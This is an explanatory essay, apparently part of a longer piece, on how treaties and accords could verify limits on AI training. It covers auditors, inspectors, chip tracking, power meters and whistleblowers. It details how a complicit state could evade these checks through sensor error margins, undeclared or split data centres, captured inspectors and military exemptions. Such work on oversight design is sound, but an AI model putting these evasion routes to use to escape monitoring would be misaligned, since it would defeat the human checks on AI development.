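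Outside auditors are about to start work at some of the largest operators, though for a different purpose. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), a voluntary agreement of September 2026. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. A committee of each company's board is due to review compliance by the end of January.

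The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company hires its own auditors and presumably pays them. The auditors report to a committee of independent directors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of the accord's four layers of control has a second outsider repeat the auditors' tests.

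| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat after the reform | The accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, by lot | The AI company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | Presumably the AI company |
| Who checks the auditor's work | The pollution board, which rarely used the reports | Backcheckers | A committee of the company's board |

The accord therefore resembles the system under which Gujarat's auditors routinely reported dirty factories as clean. It is looser in one way, because Gujarat's court had limited how long an audit firm could keep a client.

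The companies have less reason to want a false report, however, than a Gujarat factory, which could lose its electricity after a bad audit. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. An auditor who finds a fault may embarrass a company but can't get it closed. If Congress wrote the accord into law, which its text mentions as a possibility, the companies would have much more to lose from an honest report. They would also have already chosen their auditors, so it would be easier to give that choice to somebody else before the accord becomes law.

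These auditors will examine whether a company's safety controls work, not how many operations its chips performed or for whom, so a treaty on training runs would need its own audit of operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did and let outsiders check it, partly by rerunning some of the declared work. The operator passes if the hours it can't account for are too few for a banned run.

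The treaty body could pay for these audits with a flat charge on every installed chip and assign the auditors itself. A lottery like Gujarat's may be impractical at first, because few firms know how to do this work and many of those will want AI companies as clients. Regular rotation among the available firms would still stop operators from picking a lenient one.

Backchecks could use records that the operator doesn't control, such as the chip seller's invoices and the electricity company's meter. Suppose an operator with 10,000 H100s declares that half were idle in March. Running all of them takes about 10 megawatts, and idle chips draw much less, so a meter reading of 10 megawatts throughout the month would contradict the declaration. In a complicit state, the electricity company may answer to the same government as the operator, in which case the treaty body would need its own meter.

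## Verifying AI limits in an uncooperative host state

A treaty body can install its own meter in a data centre only if it knows the data centre exists and the host state lets the meter stay. Several research groups have designed checks for a government that wants to cheat. These checks are most convincing at sites the government has declared, although many still need years of engineering. They protect much less against data centres the government has kept secret.

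### A treaty run by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its researchers want nobody to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, until somebody knows how to make it safe. The draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations.

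Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site. States would have 120 days to find these chips and move them there. They would file a register with serial numbers, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. Inspectors would monitor new chips from the factory onward, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

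Inspectors, cameras and sensors would watch the declared sites continuously. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site. A developer would therefore have to bribe two people whose governments distrust each other. However, either inspector could hold up a lawful run and ask for money, as happened to truckers on the road from Aceh.

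Continuous monitoring is necessary because large sites compute so quickly. If 1,000 H100s take a month to pass 10²⁴ operations, 100,000 take about seven hours. The draft also lets states demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the MIRI Technical Governance Team says would happen within 24 hours. At a large declared site, inspectors could arrive after the run had finished. Challenge inspections are more useful against hidden sites, because a hall full of undeclared chips is itself a breach and would be hard to empty in a day.

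The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. The Council would fund the technical body that carries out the treaty and appoint its director. Council decisions need consensus, so neither country could dismiss the director alone, but each could veto the technical body's decisions. A complicit American or Chinese government could therefore block a new inspection method that threatened to expose it. The director could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

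Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept this because they think no treaty can work without both countries. Each would use its own intelligence agencies to watch for breaches by the other and would respond to them itself. For violators in general, Scher and colleagues describe responses that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. A country that left the treaty would have a year to help neutralise its large chip clusters and would still face these measures if it raced ahead with AI development. Such threats are believable against a small country that imports all its chips but much less so against a nuclear power that makes its own, so the treaty would be weakest against the two states that host the most of the computing it restricts.

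### Six ways to watch a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a government, its chip makers and its data-centre operators may work together to deceive inspectors. It proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so a state that gets past one may still fail another.

| Layer | What it observes | Who controls the equipment | What does not exist yet |
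|---|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | The code and data each chip used, in a record that the chip signs | The operator owns the chip, and its maker designed the feature | Features secure enough to resist a hostile government |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Both sides approve the device, which sits in the host's building | Taps that cover every link, and software to interpret the traffic |
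| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Both sides approve the device, which sits in the host's building | A reliable way to convert readings into operations |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever staff decide to report | The treaty body secures the meeting place | A programme for AI that all sides accept |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | No equipment needed | Reliable lie detection, which Baker and colleagues don't want anyone to develop |
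| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted messages and hacking reveal | The country doing the spying | Nothing essential |

Chip features could give the fullest record, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that the suspect owns. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could forge its records. The most useful person to bribe would be an engineer at the chip maker who knows of a weakness or can add one, and a complicit state could order its own chip maker to add one. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security rating. Replacing 4 million H100s because these features were flawed would cost about $120 billion.

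Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices that both sides can design together and attach to existing chips. A bribed technician could still install a doctored device, so inspectors would do a kind of backcheck by taking apart a random sample. A complicit state could also encrypt the traffic and withhold the key, or run a second power cable around the meter.

A state could also hide work within the sensors' margin of error. If sensors can be wrong by 5 per cent, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could conceal the output of 5,000 chips, which is enough to pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six days. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to detect work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Running 3,000 H100s for three months would exceed MIRI's limit about nine times over, so their methods could catch a leading AI project and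 still miss many breaches of the MIRI treaty.

### What the staff know

The verification layers that rely on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues suggest that staff regularly visit an office that the treaty body has secured against eavesdropping. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host couldn't tell who had talked. Inspecting factories that nobody has complained about hides informants in much the same way.

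At these meetings, staff could check what their employer had declared about their own work. An engineer might notice that the declaration leaves out a job he ran in March, even if he didn't know the job was illegal.

Large projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a breach, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. But a complicit state would choose loyal people and tell few of them what they were working on. With 20 people who each had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be only 2 per cent. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a breach.

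Foreign intelligence agencies can spy on a host state even if it refuses visits and interviews. But they work for their own governments, which may prefer to keep quiet about an ally's breach.

### How soon the technology could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin School, July 2025) rates several kinds of agreement by how well states could verify them. It concludes that states could not verify rules about what data centres compute if the rules were introduced immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. The work would include installing special monitoring hardware and building a data centre that rival states could both verify, where computers would check confidential records without revealing them.

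Scher and Thiergart think that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. One of their suggestions is to divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry the text that a finished model writes but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model across several groups. Inspectors would have to visit and keep monitoring the connections, but they wouldn't need to see the operator's code. The host state could expel the inspectors, but not secretly.

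### Inspectors whom the industry wants to hire

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

A company might therefore not need to offer a bribe. Suppose an inspector earning $120,000 a year hopes the company he inspects will later hire him for $1 million a year. Over five years, that job would pay him $4.4 million more than remaining an inspector, and he could be lenient without anyone mentioning the job. Backchecks would work against this as they do against bribes. A treaty body could also make former inspectors wait a few years before joining companies they had inspected, but it would have to pay them more to accept the restriction.

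Andersson Sundén and colleagues also examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties. Under treaties between two countries, each side nearly always inspected the other. After the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, thirty American inspectors spent thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members were about ten times as likely to use inspectors from an international organisation, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend using such inspectors for AI.

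Inspectors from a rival country are harder for the host to bribe, because their own government watches for signs that they have changed sides. The host also has more reason to fear that they are spies. The host is more likely to admit neutral inspectors, but their employer has to supervise them better than Saybolt supervised its team leader in Iraq.

### Data centres that nobody declared

Baker and colleagues point out that a state will cheat where it is least likely to get caught. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of breaches at declared sites but only 20 per cent at secret ones, a sensible violator will build a secret site. The treaty's real detection rate is then 20 per cent, and better sensors at the declared sites wouldn't raise it.

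Many technical designs don't address this problem. In one 2026 proposal for countries that barely trust each other, network taps send out only short digital fingerprints of the traffic. The operator must later produce random samples of the data that match the fingerprints. If 300 samples are all clean, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the traffic is false. But the samples come only from sites with taps. The proposal's author acknowledges that a government and its companies could build data centres the inspectors know nothing about, but treats this as a mostly political problem outside the design.

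Larger sites are easier for outsiders to find. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 H100s hard to hide and those with 10,000 probably easy enough for intelligence agencies to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, which would be enough to break MIRI's limit, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

A site with 1,000 H100s draws about one megawatt, which is normal for a factory. Electricity records could reveal it if the power company is honest and the site doesn't generate its own power. A small data centre inside a working factory would be hard to notice from above.

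Hiding a site more carefully usually involves more people. A state could build a data centre underwater, but Baker and colleagues note that few companies have done so, and those companies' staff would be potential witnesses. Suppliers of chips, cooling equipment and other specialised parts also have records that could lead inspectors to a site. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and supplier records as supplements, because a determined state can evade either. They mainly help inspectors decide where to ask for access.

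### Training across many small sites

Developers have usually trained a large model in one place because the chips must exchange huge amounts of data after every small step. Newer methods let groups of chips work independently for longer and exchange less data. Harack and colleagues plan for a future in which spreading a training run over many sites loses little efficiency, so their checks have to cover small data centres too.

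A state could replace one 10-megawatt data centre with ten 1-megawatt ones, which satellites are more likely to miss, but outsiders would then have ten chances to find a site. If the large site had a 60 per cent chance of discovery in a year and each small one had a 10 per cent chance, the risk of losing at least one small site would be 65 per cent, so splitting would not reduce the risk of discovery. If each small site had only a 3 per cent chance, that risk would drop to 26 per cent. These figures assume that each discovery is independent, which may not hold because a government that controls the grid and the police could protect all ten sites in the same way.

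A more extreme version is possible under the MIRI draft, which lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside the declared sites. Sixty-three groups of 16 would contain just over 1,000 chips. The draft forbids owners to link the groups for banned training, but no one can enforce that rule without detecting the link.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret buildings. Nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of factories, while a secret site could be anywhere. Tracking would work well against a host that imports all its chips. It would be harder in China, which is building its own chip industry and could leave some of those chips unregistered. Inspectors would also have to find the many existing chips whose owners are unknown.

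A treaty member could also put a secret project in a country that never joined. The MIRI team warns that even this possibility would make members suspicious of one another. The draft treaty forbids members to fund or assist banned research anywhere, and the team wants to deny chips to non-members so that few places could host such a project.

Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips in declared sites may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines the process at home. They rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to address this risk.

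### Favoured companies in Chinese provinces

Officials below the central government could also cause a breach in China. One critic of another treaty proposal expects some local governments to shield AI companies from inspection. Beijing judges local leaders largely by growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both, along with prestige. Officials might delay inspectors, help a company shape its safety assessment or filter what national regulators hear. They would not need a bribe to do this, although local leaders often have informal deals with businesses.

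The critic suggests verifying AI limits by combining international checks with central government inspections that bypass local authorities, as China did for air pollution. Between 2013 and 2017, authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. This changed when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Central officers also seem to have helped curb illegal CFC-11, which supports the idea.

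But central inspection works only if Beijing wants the limit kept. If Beijing doesn't, tighter control over the provinces would make it easier for it to hide violations.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way for outsiders to judge whether a host government is complicit in a breach or has been betrayed by its own officials or companies. The government should normally learn of a breach on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the breach, it has probably been betrayed, but if it stays silent, it may be complicit. This is a useful clue, but Beijing would also stay silent if provincial officials hid a breach from it, so silence is a better reason for closer inspection than for sanctions.

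The critic also warns that writing about these risks can feed hostility towards China and people of Chinese descent, and thinks the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement. A treaty could apply the same checks to every member, since it could hardly single out one member's local officials as untrustworthy. It could also offer equipment and training as technical support, which would give international staff a reason to be present.

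### The United States

American local governments compete for data centres too, and most states offer them tax breaks. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and powered it partly with gas turbines. It applied for permits for 15 turbines, but in April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35. The mayor said only 15 were switched on, but thermal images then showed heat coming from at least 33.

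The dispute concerned air pollution, and the company maintained that it was following the law. But a treaty inspector who had relied on permits or on the mayor would have badly underestimated the site's power supply. Private citizens with an aircraft and a thermal camera got a more accurate picture. They could fly freely over Memphis, but they couldn't have done so over a military base or in many other countries.

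The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. A complicit American or Chinese government could therefore hide a training run more easily in a military data centre, unless automatic checks there were as reliable as an inspector's visit.

The United States has also kept very large secrets. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and the public learned its purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima. No whistleblower had exposed it, but Soviet intelligence had known long before from spies inside the project.

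### The Gulf states

In the Gulf, the governments that would enforce a limit also back the companies it would restrict. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up Humain, that country's main AI company. A local inspector who reported either company would be accusing his country's rulers, so he would have a strong reason to stay silent even if nobody bribed him.

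G42 and Humain both depend on American chips, which gives Washington some control over them. In 2023 G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements that the department's export-control bureau would oversee.

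Those terms serve American security but do not cap training. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 35,000 of them would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 20 hours. A treaty could add its own conditions to chip sales, and a host that can't make chips would risk losing its next shipment if it broke them. But American companies profit from Gulf data centres, so Washington might be slow to punish a breach there.

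### Who will ask for an inspection

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that other states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power protects the violator. The same problem would arise if a Gulf state broke an AI treaty and the United States objected to an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual readings automatically trigger inspections, so that no government has to make an accusation.

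Suppose a treaty covers 1,000 declared sites, and inspectors visit any site whose power reading is more than 20 per cent above its declared level. If each honest site sets off a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, inspectors would make about ten unnecessary visits a month, which a well-funded body could manage. Baker and colleagues suggest asking questions first, then moving to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown or partial penalties if doubts remain. Automatic triggers can't detect a secret site that has no meter, so inspectors would still need a tip to find one.

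### Secrets and power

The companies and governments under inspection have good reason to worry about theft. A trained model may have cost billions of dollars, but a thief can copy it onto a few hard drives. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check confidential records on a small, isolated group of computers. The treaty body would supply and operate the machines, while the host would guard the outer room and search people as they leave. The computers could output as little as a yes or no on whether the site had complied.

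Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a rival government could defeat these precautions by bribing a guard to let secrets out. They reply that companies already take this risk with the staff of their own data centres. That is a fair answer for a site run by one company, but a jointly run site that held records from several companies would be worth a much larger bribe.

The objection is strongest for military computing. Harack and colleagues expect states to use AI for intelligence and weapons, where the openness that proves compliance can also expose a weakness. They rate detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as only partly verifiable even after five years of work.

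Another objection is that the treaty would give governments dangerous powers. The MIRI draft would have them track chips and researchers, and it allows for features that let the Executive Council switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, a superintelligent AI could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

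That reply will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the new powers. Baker and colleagues offer a more general answer, which is to limit checks to projects with thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s would cover many universities and small companies, so the objection applies more strongly to its draft. A complicit government could also use a register of AI researchers to find the people most likely to inform on it.

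### What governments have signed

None of the main international declarations on AI in 2026 requires a country to admit inspectors. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing only "where appropriate". After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that month, Trump said they had agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details. The UN Secretary-General has asked countries to create a global framework with independent oversight within a year.
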